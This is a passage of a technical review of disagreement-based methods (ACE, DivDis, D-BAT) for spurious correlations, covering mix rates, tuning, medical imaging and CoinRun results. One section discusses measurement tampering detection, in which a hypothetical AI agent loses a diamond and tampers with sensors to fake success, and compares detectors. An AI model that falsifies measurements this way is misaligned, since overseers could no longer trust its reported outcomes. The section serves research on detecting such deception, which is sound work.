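Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets, all with a complete spurious correlation in the source data. Three are synthetic, with balanced classes: the grid of four tight clusters, MNIST-CIFAR, and a version of MNIST-Fashion that pairs the digits with tops and bottoms. The other three are Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and Multi-NLI-CC-Binary.

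The experiments used target sets with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each dataset, and each method was trained three times from different random seeds. ACE was run with two lower bounds, 0.1 for users who expect few decorrelating inputs and 0.5 for those who expect many. All methods used a ResNet-50 for photographs and composite images, a BERT language model for sentences and a small network for the grid. D-BAT's two separate models each got half the batch size and half the training time.

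The main measure was the gain in accuracy for both concepts over ordinary training, averaged over the six datasets. ACE 0.1 did best at r = 0.1, but its performance relative to the other methods fell as the mix rate rose. ACE 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and poorly when the true rate was below its bound. Daniels and colleagues conclude that ACE does best when its bound holds and is fairly close to the actual mix rate, while the earlier methods do worse when the mix rate is far from the one their losses assume. This is what we would expect from the propositions about proper scoring.

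The paper plots results for each dataset, and these mostly follow the same pattern. The exceptions are Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, where DivDis learned the intended concept better than the shortcut, although ordinary training prefers the shortcut on both. On Waterbirds-CC, the label-frequency term may be the cause, since it can penalise a head that has learned the background. Part of ACE's lead on these two datasets therefore comes from the shortcut head, so someone who only wants a bird classifier would gain less from switching to ACE than the main measure suggests.

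The other, more surprising exception is that on the three realistic datasets, ACE 0.5 had roughly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate, including those below its bound. One would expect it to fail at r = 0.1, where even perfect heads would get false pseudo-labels on about four fifths of the images it selects.

The choice of measure could explain this. Worst-group accuracy depends only on the head for the intended concept, and only on the group it handles worst. Forcing the heads apart too strongly could improve accuracy on landbirds in front of lakes while making the bird head worse on ordinary images and damaging the background head. That damage would affect the main measure, but it would affect worst-group accuracy only if another group became the worst. A user who cares mainly about the worst group may therefore do better with a bound that is too high, though three datasets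 with three seeds each are limited evidence for this.

### Two problems with the comparison

Daniels and colleagues do not state the mix rate of the test images in the sweep, and the size of any gain depends on it. If ordinary training gives two copies of the shortcut, a perfect method could gain 25 points on a balanced test set, whatever the target mix rate. If the test images had the same mix as the target data, the same method could gain 5 points at r = 0.1 and 50 at r = 1.

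The ranking of methods at a single mix rate is meaningful whether or not the test set is fixed across rates. But comparing results between mix rates, such as how much ACE's advantage shrinks from r = 0.5 to r = 0.1, requires a fixed test set. The worst-group results avoid this problem because they do not depend on how common each group is.

The tuning may also have favoured ACE. The weight on the disagreement loss varied more between datasets than any other setting. Daniels and colleagues chose this weight for each method using target data at its default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, then used the same weight at all five mix rates. They report that the best settings varied little in early experiments, yet they expect D-BAT's best weight to depend on the mix rate.

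Daniels and colleagues chose the weights by *validation loss*, the training objective measured on held-out source and target inputs, with the disagreement loss given a weight of 1. This criterion is realistic because it needs no target labels. It suits ACE, whose loss is low when the heads match the concepts. For D-BAT at any mix rate below 1, however, it favors heads that disagree on ordinary images. They acknowledge that the criterion is less principled for the two earlier methods. To reduce the problem, they used source loss alone to decide which stage of D-BAT's training to keep, but still chose its weight by validation loss.

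So D-BAT's low scores in this comparison partly reflect the difficulty of tuning it without labels. That difficulty matters to anyone who wants to use D-BAT, but the scores don't show how well it could do at r = 0.1 with the best weight. Benoit and colleagues tuned separately for each mix rate with labelled data and still found that D-BAT did best at r = 1, so better tuning would probably narrow ACE's lead without reversing it.

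### The cost of a wrong lower bound

If the bound b is higher than the true mix rate r, some of the selected images get false pseudo-labels. With perfect ranking of the whole pool, this fraction is 1 − r/b of the selected images. If b is lower than r, the heads can classify some decorrelating images in any way that fits the source labels. With the same perfect ranking, this fraction is 1 − b/r of the decorrelating images.

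| True mix rate | Bound 0.1: false pseudo-labels | Bound 0.1: decorrelating images left free | Bound 0.5: false pseudo-labels | Bound 0.5: decorrelating images left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |

The sweep, which covers the last four rows, gives some evidence of both drawbacks. ACE 0.5 did poorly on the main measure at r = 0.1 and 0.25, and ACE 0.1 fell behind at high mix rates.

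In principle, a bound that is too high does more harm than one that is too low, because it trains the heads on false labels. If the bound is too low, the outcome depends on how the network generalizes, and a network that has learned to separate bird from background on the clearest 10% of images may well apply the same rule to the rest. This suggests choosing a low bound when in doubt, at least for someone who needs both concepts.

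No experiment matches the first row. ACE 0.1 did well at r = 0.1, where its bound was exactly right, but at r = 0.01 the same setting would give false pseudo-labels to nine out of ten selected images. A user would have to lower the bound to 0.01, which causes the rounding problems described earlier when each batch has 64 target images. Daniels and colleagues did not test a mix rate or a fixed bound below 0.1, so their results do not show whether ACE works when one input in a hundred is decorrelating.

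### Raising the bound gradually

ACE raises its lower bound from 0 in equal steps, one after each epoch (a pass through the training data). Daniels and colleagues repeated the sweep without this schedule. The schedule made a substantial difference to ACE 0.5 at low mix rates, but only a modest one to ACE 0.1.

A rough calculation shows why it could matter so much. Image models trained for five epochs. If the bound reached 0.5 in the last one, it would have been 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. At r = 0.1 with perfect ranking, the fraction of correct pseudo-labels is then:

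| Epoch | Bound | Correct pseudo-labels with the schedule | Correct pseudo-labels without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None selected | 20% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.375 | 27% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

The schedule lets the heads first learn to disagree from a selection that is mostly right, with the bad selections coming later, whereas without it most pseudo-labels are false from the start. The real ranking in the second epoch would be far from perfect, since the heads have learned only from the source labels by then, but the schedule should still make a large difference. Early stopping may also help if it keeps a version of the network from before the bound rose too far.

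This makes ACE less sensitive to an overestimated mix rate than its proof suggests, because the model still trains on some correct pseudo-labels. The schedule helps less at r = 0.01, where only 8% of the pseudo-labels would be correct in the second epoch with the same steps.

### Separate or combined groups

The choice between separate and combined disagreement groups also had a large effect. Daniels and colleagues tried both versions on all six datasets. Separate groups did better on the three balanced synthetic datasets, and combined groups did better on the three unbalanced realistic ones. The main comparison likewise used separate groups for the synthetic datasets and combined groups for the realistic ones.

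The group sizes explain this. The table gives the fraction of all target inputs in the smaller disagreement group.

| Dataset | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic datasets | 5% | 25% |
| Waterbirds-CC | 2% | 10% |
| Multi-NLI-CC-Binary | 0.6% | 3% |
| CelebA-CC | 0.2% | 1% |

With separate groups and an equal split, ACE 0.1 assumes that each group makes up at least 5% of the data, and ACE 0.5 assumes at least 25%. These percentages are exactly right for the synthetic datasets but too high for all three realistic ones. On CelebA-CC at r = 0.5, ACE 0.5 with separate groups would select 16 images per batch as blond men, although an average batch has fewer than one.

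Combining the groups fixes that, but it also allows wrong pairs, such as the "or" and "and" rules for birds and water. This may be why it did worse on the balanced datasets.

The main results show the better of two versions of ACE for each dataset, chosen using Daniels and colleagues' knowledge of how balanced the dataset was. A user with unlabelled deployment data does not know how many decorrelating inputs there are or how they divide between the two directions. They might guess the split from the labels, since rare classes tend to produce small groups, but they could overestimate or underestimate the balance.

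### Inferring the mix rate from validation loss

Daniels and colleagues propose choosing the lower bound from the data by training ACE with many bounds and keeping the highest one whose validation loss is still low. ACE averages its loss over the selected images in each group, so losses for different bounds are on the same scale. Good heads should have about the same low validation loss at every bound up to the true mix rate, and a higher loss beyond it.

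The size of the rise is easy to calculate for heads that match the true concepts and give 99% to the right label. At r = 0.1, with two equal groups, the loss would be:

| Lower bound | False pseudo-labels | ACE loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 0.12 | 17% | 1.57 |
| 0.15 | 33% | 3.10 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 7.39 |

The true mix rate would be obvious for such heads, but trained heads can adapt. Given a bound of 0.2, they may learn to disagree about, say, all dark photographs, including the held-out ones. The loss would then rise less, and the estimate would be too high.

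Daniels and colleagues varied the total lower bound and the bound for the smaller group together. The smaller group can make up at most half of the total, so the possible combinations form a triangle. They smoothed the resulting validation losses with a Gaussian density estimate and tested the procedure on the four image datasets. The signal was very strong on the two synthetic datasets, MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion, and moderately strong on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Realistic images may contain more irrelevant features for the heads to disagree about, which would explain the difference.

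A user also needs a rule for how much of a rise is too much. Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound "within 20th percentile validation loss density". They call this threshold ad hoc because they picked it knowing the true mix rate and the test accuracy, neither of which a user would know for a new dataset. They leave the question of whether the same threshold works on other datasets to future work.

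The rule itself is somewhat ambiguous. In their discussion of limitations, Daniels and colleagues describe it as 20% of the *range* of validation loss, which is a different criterion. The difference could matter a lot for rare inputs. A simplified version has a single row of bounds, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.5, and the same ideal heads as before. In this version, a percentile rule keeps the fifth of the bounds with the lowest losses, however high those losses are, while a range rule keeps every bound whose loss is no more than a fifth of the way from the lowest to the highest.

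| True mix rate | Bound chosen by the percentile rule | Bound chosen by the range rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

At r = 0.1, both rules work. At r = 0.01, the percentile rule picks a bound ten times too high, because a fifth of the bounds always pass. The real procedure uses a two-dimensional grid and a smoothed estimate, so these numbers may not apply to it. Still, anyone who plans to use this kind of rule at low mix rates should test it there first.

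The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since each bound requires a new training run. ACE can select only whole images, so with 64 target images per batch, the total effectively changes in steps of about 1.6%. Distinguishing a mix rate of 0.01 from one of 0.02 would require larger batches.

Validation loss is useful for other choices too. Daniels and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between ACE's validation loss and its test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the correlation was good only where the mix rate suited the method. Loss on the source data alone was uncorrelated with test performance for DivDis, and for ACE a lower source loss went with worse performance. This is further reason to doubt Lee and colleagues' suggestion that source labels are enough to tune DivDis. When decorrelating inputs are rare, being able to choose settings without target labels may be as valuable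 as ACE's higher accuracy, as long as the lower bound is roughly right.

### Who tested ACE

Most of the evidence for ACE comes from people with an interest in it. Armstrong and Gorman, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worked on HappyFaces for Aligned AI. The company has a patent pending on the method and partly funded the 2025 study, which also received a grant from the US National Institute on Aging. Gorman, the company's chief executive, was already promoting ACE two years earlier, when she told Fortune (2023) that it was much better at avoiding the kind of spurious connections that conventional training produces.

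The same two researchers, with others, tested an ACE agent in a video game and reported the test in *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). The 2025 paper includes a test on detecting tampered measurements.

Daniels and colleagues tested their own method, as is common in machine learning, and they are open about several weaknesses. They call ACE's sensitivity to the lower bound a fundamental limitation and report unfavourable results, such as its poor performance when the bound is too high. Still, the paper is a preprint from September 2025, and there does not seem to be an independent test of ACE. Benoit and colleagues independently tested DivDis and D-BAT within two years and found that both depended heavily on the pretrained network. The 2025 comparison used only one kind of network for each type of data, so nobody knows whether ACE is equally sensitive to the choice of network.

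## Results on data closer to deployment

The experimenters chose the mix rate in the controlled experiments, but in real data it has to be measured. In the tests of DivDis and ACE on more realistic data, it was mostly either not measured or changed before training. We can't learn about rare inputs from these results without first working out how often the concepts implied different labels in the unlabelled data.

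### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a thin tube visible on X-rays. A classifier trained to detect pneumothorax can therefore learn to detect drains, which makes it least reliable for untreated patients.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in a network trained on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without (0.5 is chance).

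Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with two heads on the same collection. For comparison, they used pseudo-labelling, which trains a single model on its own predictions for the unlabelled images.

| Method | AUC, all cases | AUC, cases with a drain | AUC, cases without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

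DivDis improved the AUC for untreated cases by 0.020, and pseudo-labelling by only 0.004, so most of the gain seems to come from the disagreement loss. But the gap between the two groups only narrowed from 0.187 to 0.165. Accuracy rose more, from 88.3% to 93.4%, but it is a poor guide here because a classifier that labelled every image in the standard test split as showing no pneumothorax would score about 90%.

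This problem was also easier than Waterbirds-CC in one respect, because drains and pneumothorax are not perfectly correlated. The labelled data therefore presumably included many untreated cases for the heads to learn from.

Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images so that those with and without a drain were equally common. They don't say whether this ratio covers all the images or only the pneumothorax cases, and the mix rate r depends on the answer. If every unlabelled image showed a pneumothorax, r would be 0.5. If a tenth of them did, and half of those had no drain, the untreated cases would add only 0.05 to r. The rest of r would come from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. They clearly did not use the natural proportions, but the result can't be placed confidently on the curve.

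### How often drains and pneumothorax come apart

Published counts of drains in CXR-14 differ. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, labelled the pneumothorax cases in his team's test set and found drains in 80% of them. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 cases in the standard test split, or 63%. Their labels come from Cheplygina et al. (2023), *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*.

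The AUCs provide a rough check. If both groups of positive cases are scored against the same negatives, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size:

$$\text{AUC} = w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

Here w is the share of positive cases with a drain. The results for ordinary training in Lee and colleagues' table give a w of about 0.59. The AUCs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report (0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without) also imply about 0.59, well below their stated 80%. They may have used different negatives for the two groups, but a share of around 60% fits most of these numbers.

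Between 20% and 40% of the pneumothorax cases have no drain. Cheplygina et al. extracted 5,302 pneumothorax images, 4.7% of the full collection, so cases without a drain make up only about 1% to 2% of all images.

The full mix rate also includes the opposite case, a drain without a pneumothorax, for which the data are poor. In the test split that Pedersen and colleagues used, a neural network labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 negative images as having a drain. Adding the 973 untreated cases would make r about 0.45. This figure is hard to trust because the network learned to recognise drains only from pneumothorax images, and nearly half seems a very high share for patients without the condition. Pedersen and colleagues also call these labels "not completely reliable", but the errors they found would make the count too low, since the network had missed a drain in three of the five images they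 inspected.

The next table shows how much the mix rate of this test split depends on that one number.

| Share of negative images with a drain | Mix rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 46% (the network's labels) | 0.45 |

Untreated pneumothorax cases make up only 3.8% of the images in every row, so a method could have many decorrelating inputs but few of the ones that matter most to patients.

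Some of the most useful cases to detect are even rarer. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a search of 20,000 X-ray studies for pneumothoraces that the original radiology reports had missed. The search combined an image classifier with software that read the reports, and a radiologist confirmed nine cases, or 0.045% of the studies. This is not a mix rate, because it excludes the many untreated cases that do get reported and any missed cases the search may have overlooked. At that rate, a pool would need about 6,700 studies to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such case.

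Researchers studying this shortcut often set the mix rate by hand. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which tests a different remedy, 75% of the positive images in the training and validation data have a drain and 75% of the negative ones do not, which is a mix rate of 0.25. The test sets have 100 images each, divided equally among the four combinations. When choosing one image per patient, the experimenters prioritized images where drain and disease disagree. Setting the rate by hand makes sense for comparing remedies, but it means these images are no longer rare.

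Some encouraging evidence suggests that an ordinary network represents untreated cases differently from treated ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the features of the pneumothorax images without using the drain labels. A drain appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same procedure did not work on X-rays of limbs and joints. Surgical hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images there, and the two clusters had almost equal shares of it (29% and 26%). The procedure also failed to isolate degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal images, so rarity can't fully explain the failure.

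### Tumour images from a new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small image patches from lymph node tissue, and the task is to identify whether a patch contains a tumour. Lee and colleagues used 455,954 labelled patches and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital that does not appear in the labelled data. They did not alter the benchmark's unlabelled set. They compared their results with the benchmark developers' figures for other methods that also train on unlabelled data.

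| Method | Accuracy on new-hospital data |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% |
| DANN | 68.4% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% |
| CORAL | 77.9% |
| NoisyStudent | 86.7% |
| DivDis | 90.4% |

DivDis leads NoisyStudent by 3.7 points, with reported uncertainties of 1.8 and 1.7 respectively. DivDis presumably also had slightly more information, since by default it uses 16 target labels to choose between its heads. The result is still good evidence that disagreement on unlabelled data can help under a data shift that nobody designed.

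We can learn much less about rare inputs from the Camelyon17 result, because nobody has identified the competing concept. The second head might depend on the stain colour, the scanner or something with no name. In Waterbirds, an experimenter knows that the shortcut is the background and can count the images on which it fails. Lee and colleagues do not report what the rejected Camelyon17 head learned or how often it disagreed with the chosen one.

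Assuming the labels are right, the mix rate between the intended concept and any rule a network has learned is that rule's error rate on the target data, which is 0.32 for pseudo-labelling and 0.13 for NoisyStudent. Patches on which a learned rule disagreed with the tumour concept were therefore fairly common, as one would expect after a change of hospital, which can alter every image at once. A gradual change that first affects one image in a hundred would initially cause far fewer such disagreements.

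The pool is also so large that even at r = 0.01 it would contain about 6,000 decorrelating patches, far more decorrelating examples than the Waterbirds target set has at r = 0.5. Success on Camelyon17 could depend on the number of decorrelating patches as much as on their fraction of the pool.

### Detecting tampered measurements

The test with the clearest low mix rate uses language models. Suppose an AI agent has to protect a diamond, and several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. The agent could succeed (a *real positive*), or it could lose the diamond and tamper with the sensors so that they all report success (a *fake positive*). *Measurement tampering detection* is the task of telling these two outcomes apart.

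The competing concepts are "the outcome was good" and "all the measurements are positive". They agree on a trusted set of easier cases, where the measurements are always accurate. In the untrusted set, the agent may have tampered with the measurements. The concepts disagree on the fake positives, where all the measurements are positive but the outcome was bad. These make up about 10% of the untrusted set.

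Daniels and colleagues tested ACE 0.1 and DivDis on two datasets from an existing benchmark. Diamond in a Vault uses CodeGen-350M, a language model for computer code, and Generated Stories uses Pythia-1B, a general language model. Both models are very small by current standards. The trusted cases served as source data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data. There were three other methods:

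- The first baseline trains a classifier on the trusted cases alone.
- The second baseline trains a model to predict the measurements and uses its prediction that all of them will be positive.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* learns to recognise untrusted cases where the measurements contradict one another, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering.

The score was AUROC (also called AUC) on equal numbers of real and fake positives, averaged over eight random seeds. Probing for evidence of tampering scored highest, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE scored lower than probing but far above both baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored below ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

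ACE did this without using the untrusted measurements, which the best method needs. This could matter if an agent were skilled enough never to leave a failed attempt behind. The test was also harder than the image experiments in one way, because untrusted cases are consistently more difficult than trusted ones, so the heads have more opportunities to disagree on cases where the concepts agree.

However, ACE used a lot of prior information about the task. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the concepts can disagree in only one direction, and Daniels and colleagues built this into the loss. The known direction also determines which head is the intended one, so ACE didn't need a disambiguate stage. The lower bound of 0.1 was almost exactly the true rate. An engineer might well know the direction in a tampering problem, but is less likely to know the rate.

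A good outcome always comes with positive measurements, so the two concepts cannot be statistically independent unless one of them never varies. The true pair therefore never has the lowest DivDis loss, which makes it a little surprising that DivDis beat both baselines at a mix rate of about 0.1. The loss can still be useful, perhaps because the source labels and the pretrained model constrain the heads.

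The benchmark's developers had reported lower scores for probing for evidence of tampering (0.95 and 0.86) than Daniels and colleagues did. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the starting model explain the gap. The gap on Generated Stories is large, at 0.10, so scores from the two papers should not be compared directly.

A balanced test also makes the detector look more useful than it is when tampering is rare. If the AUROC is 0.975 and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a cut-off that catches 80% of fake positives also flags about 2.7% of real ones. When 10% of the positives are fake, 77% of the flagged cases are fake, but at the same AUROC this falls to 23% when only 1% of the positives are fake.

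### A coin that moves

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to test ambiguous goals. In the basic version, the coin is always at the far right during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same rewards. In the test levels, the coin is in a random place. The paper also tried training on labelled levels in which the coin was sometimes placed elsewhere.

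Armstrong and colleagues first trained an agent in the standard way, on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their ACE agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. From these images and the earlier rewards, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could pick the correct one by comparing two pictures. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward.

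| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The test covered 50,000 new levels, so chance in the choice of levels can't explain the differences. The agent that moved right at random got the coin more than half the time, because the coin is often in its path. The relevant measure is therefore the improvement over that agent, which was 3.6 points for standard training and 16.2 for ACE. Armstrong and colleagues also show the ACE agent going back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

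The unlabelled pool contained only 50 levels, equal to 0.05% of the number of training levels. The coin had been moved in all 50, so the mix rate counted by level was close to 1, not 0.0005. The experiment shows that a small pool can be enough when it consists almost entirely of relevant cases, which is quite different from finding 50 such levels among 100,000 ordinary ones.

The rate per image could have been much lower, because in most images the agent has reached neither the coin nor the right-hand end, so both reward functions give zero. The pool had at most 2,500 time steps, and a level ends when the agent gets the coin, so there were at most 50 moments of success. Images of the agent at the right-hand end without the coin would also count as decorrelating. Armstrong and colleagues do not report the rate per image. They also do not give the lower bound they used, because ACE was still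 proprietary in 2023.

Some of the gain may have come from the extra training. How much is hard to tell without a control agent that trained on the moved-coin levels while still pursuing the right-hand end. The effect was probably small, because the extra steps were few compared with the 200 million of the original training.

### Rates of 10% and below

Measurement tampering is the only one of these tests with a reported mix rate near 10%. Its result fits the controlled ACE sweep, but it does not test lower rates.

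CXR-14 would be a good dataset for testing these methods. An experimenter could leave the images in their natural proportions, pay radiologists to check a sample of negative images for drains, and test several lower bounds. The full dataset should contain roughly 1,000 to 2,000 untreated pneumothorax cases, enough to learn from if a method can find them among more than 100,000 other images.

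## How many labels would do the same work

A hospital that already has 100,000 chest X-rays on file may find it easier to pay a radiologist to label images for a few hours than to collect more. It could use a few labels on target inputs to find which trained head matches the intended concept, or add labelled decorrelating inputs to the training data to break the complete correlation. Choosing a head takes far fewer labels, but it only works if one of the heads has learned the intended concept.

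### A bound for choosing a head

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the number of labels this choice requires. Suppose a user labels m random target inputs and keeps the head with the fewest errors on them. Let Δ be the difference between the true error rates of the best head and the second best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true value, says that a head's measured error is off by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. If every measured error is within Δ/2 of the true one, the best head comes out ahead. Setting ε = Δ/2 and adding up the probabilities for N heads gives

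$$\Pr[\text{wrong head}] \le 2N e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$$

To keep this below δ, the user needs

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

If one head matches the intended concept exactly and the other matches the shortcut, their error rates are 0 and r, so Δ = r. With two heads and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the second column of this table:

| Mix rate | Labels according to the bound | Random labels for a 95% chance of one decorrelating input |
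|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 87,641 | 299 |

The third column shows how loose the bound is. With perfect heads, one labelled decorrelating input is enough to identify the right one, because only one head classifies it correctly. The bound is much higher because it assumes the two error rates are estimated separately. But both heads are scored on the same inputs, and a label on an input where they agree cannot change which one is ahead. The bound therefore grows with 1/r², while the number of labels actually needed for perfect heads grows with 1/r.

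The bound grows slowly with the number of heads, N, because N appears only inside a logarithm. Going from two heads to 64 raises the bound by about 80% if Δ stays the same. But Δ could be much smaller with 64 heads, since the two best heads may be nearly identical. The bound would then be very large, even though choosing the second-best head would do no harm.

### Asking only about disputed inputs

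Lee and colleagues save labels by labelling only the inputs the heads disagree on most, which they call *active querying*. They rank the target inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions, label the top few, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them. With perfect heads, one label is enough at any mix rate above zero, as long as the pool contains a decorrelating input. An advantage of the alternative, *random querying*, is that labelling can be done before the heads exist.

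On MNIST-CIFAR, one active label was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32. The better head was right about the vehicle a little over 75% of the time. If the other head had learned only the digit, it would have scored 50%, so Δ would be about 0.25 and the bound would be 141 labels, far more than either method needed. But half of the target images were decorrelating, so this test doesn't show how well active querying works when most disagreements are mistakes.

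The earlier example of imperfect heads gives a rough idea. Those heads differed on 90% of decorrelating inputs and, by error, on 2% of the others. Suppose that the intended head is right in every real disagreement and in half of the mistaken ones, and that the user labels disputed inputs at random and goes with the majority. For a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the user needs approximately:

| Mix rate | Share of disputed inputs that are decorrelating | Labels on disputed inputs | Labels on random inputs |
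|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 3 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 31% | 25 | 870 |
| 0.001 | 4% | 1,450 | 70,000 |

Labelling 25 disputed images is a small job for most purposes. At r = 0.001, labelling takes considerable work unless the heads are more confident in their real disagreements than in their mistaken ones, in which case ranking inputs by disagreement would put the useful ones first.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that both heads make equally many mistakes. A bird is usually harder to recognise than a background, so suppose the bird head is wrong on 5% of all images and the background head is never wrong about the background. At r = 0.1, the bird head is right on 68% of the disputed images and wins the vote. At r = 0.05 the heads tie. At r = 0.01 the bird head is right on only 16%, so the user would choose the background head, and more labels would make that choice more certain.

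The bound doesn't protect against this, because its "best" head is the one with the lowest average error on the target data, which at r = 0.01 is the background head. Someone who looks at the images the heads disagree on could still notice that the bird head does better on birds in odd places and worse on blurry pictures, which a count of correct answers wouldn't show.

### Four labels against 128

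Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that train on the extra labels. They gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled target images on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The first method added the labelled images, all of them decorrelating, to the source data and trained as usual. The second, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), trains a network on the source data and then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with four labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. DivDis also used labels more efficiently than DFR when it picked the images to label at random.

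This is a large saving in labels, but DivDis also used unlabelled target data that the other two methods did not use, about 600 decorrelating images on Waterbirds-CC. The result shows that about 600 unlabelled decorrelating images and four labels can be more useful than 128 labelled images, but it does not show that four labels are enough by themselves.

The comparison also leaves out the work of finding the images. At r = 0.01, someone would have to look through about 12,800 random images to find 128 decorrelating ones. DFR's balanced set would need 32 waterbirds on land, which make up about 0.2% of the pool at that rate, so finding them would mean looking through around 16,000 images. DivDis would also have trouble at r = 0.01, because its loss no longer favours the true concepts.

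### Labelled exceptions in the training data

Many source datasets already contain a few exceptions. Lee and colleagues tested how much these help by varying the mix ratio of the MNIST-CIFAR source data. With no exceptions, ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT) did no better than guessing and far worse than DivDis. As the source data became more like the target data, the other methods became about as accurate as DivDis. If the scale is linear, a mix ratio of 0.1 means about 5% of the labelled images are exceptions, because half of the target images break the correlation.

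The original Waterbirds training set also has about 5% exceptions, 240 of 4,795 images. JTT tries to find such examples automatically, by how hard they are to classify, and gives them more weight. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of JTT and DivDis. The last two columns differ in whether the experimenters tuned each method's settings by worst-group or average accuracy.

| Method | No exceptions | 240 exceptions, tuned by worst group | 240 exceptions, tuned by average |
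|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 26.5% | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 81.0% |

When JTT was tuned by worst-group accuracy, 240 labelled exceptions helped it about as much as the unlabelled target data helped DivDis. The exceptions added little for DivDis, which already did well without them. But this tuning requires bird and background labels for a validation set, which has 1,199 images in Waterbirds, so JTT's result depended on many more labels than the 240. DivDis's performance fell much less than JTT's when the validation labels were missing.

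The ranking is different on the original CelebA data, where the task is to predict hair colour. With worst-group tuning, JTT reached 81.1% and DivDis only 55.0%, so a method that uses unlabelled data does not always match one that uses labelled exceptions well. When the methods were tuned by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

Daniels and colleagues ran their own test on the original Waterbirds in 2025 and chose its settings without using target labels. As in their main comparison, the figures assume the correct head was chosen. The last column comes from a second version of the test, in which they trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels.

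| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 75.6% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 50.3% |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis both beat ordinary training by a clear margin, so disagreement on unlabelled data still helps when the source data contain exceptions. The 3.2-point difference is too small to rank the two methods, given DivDis's standard deviation of 8.1 points. ACE 0.1 was hardly better than ordinary training on the worst group, probably because its bound was far below the target mix rate.

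Exceptions help the bird head but act as wrong labels for the background head. A landbird on water is labelled "landbird", so the background head is penalised for correctly predicting "water". This is one reason background labels help. They raised D-BAT's bird accuracy from 60.2% to 89.6%, presumably because its first model then learned the background cleanly, which gave its second model clear predictions to disagree with. People can label a background at a glance, but someone has to know that it is the competing concept.

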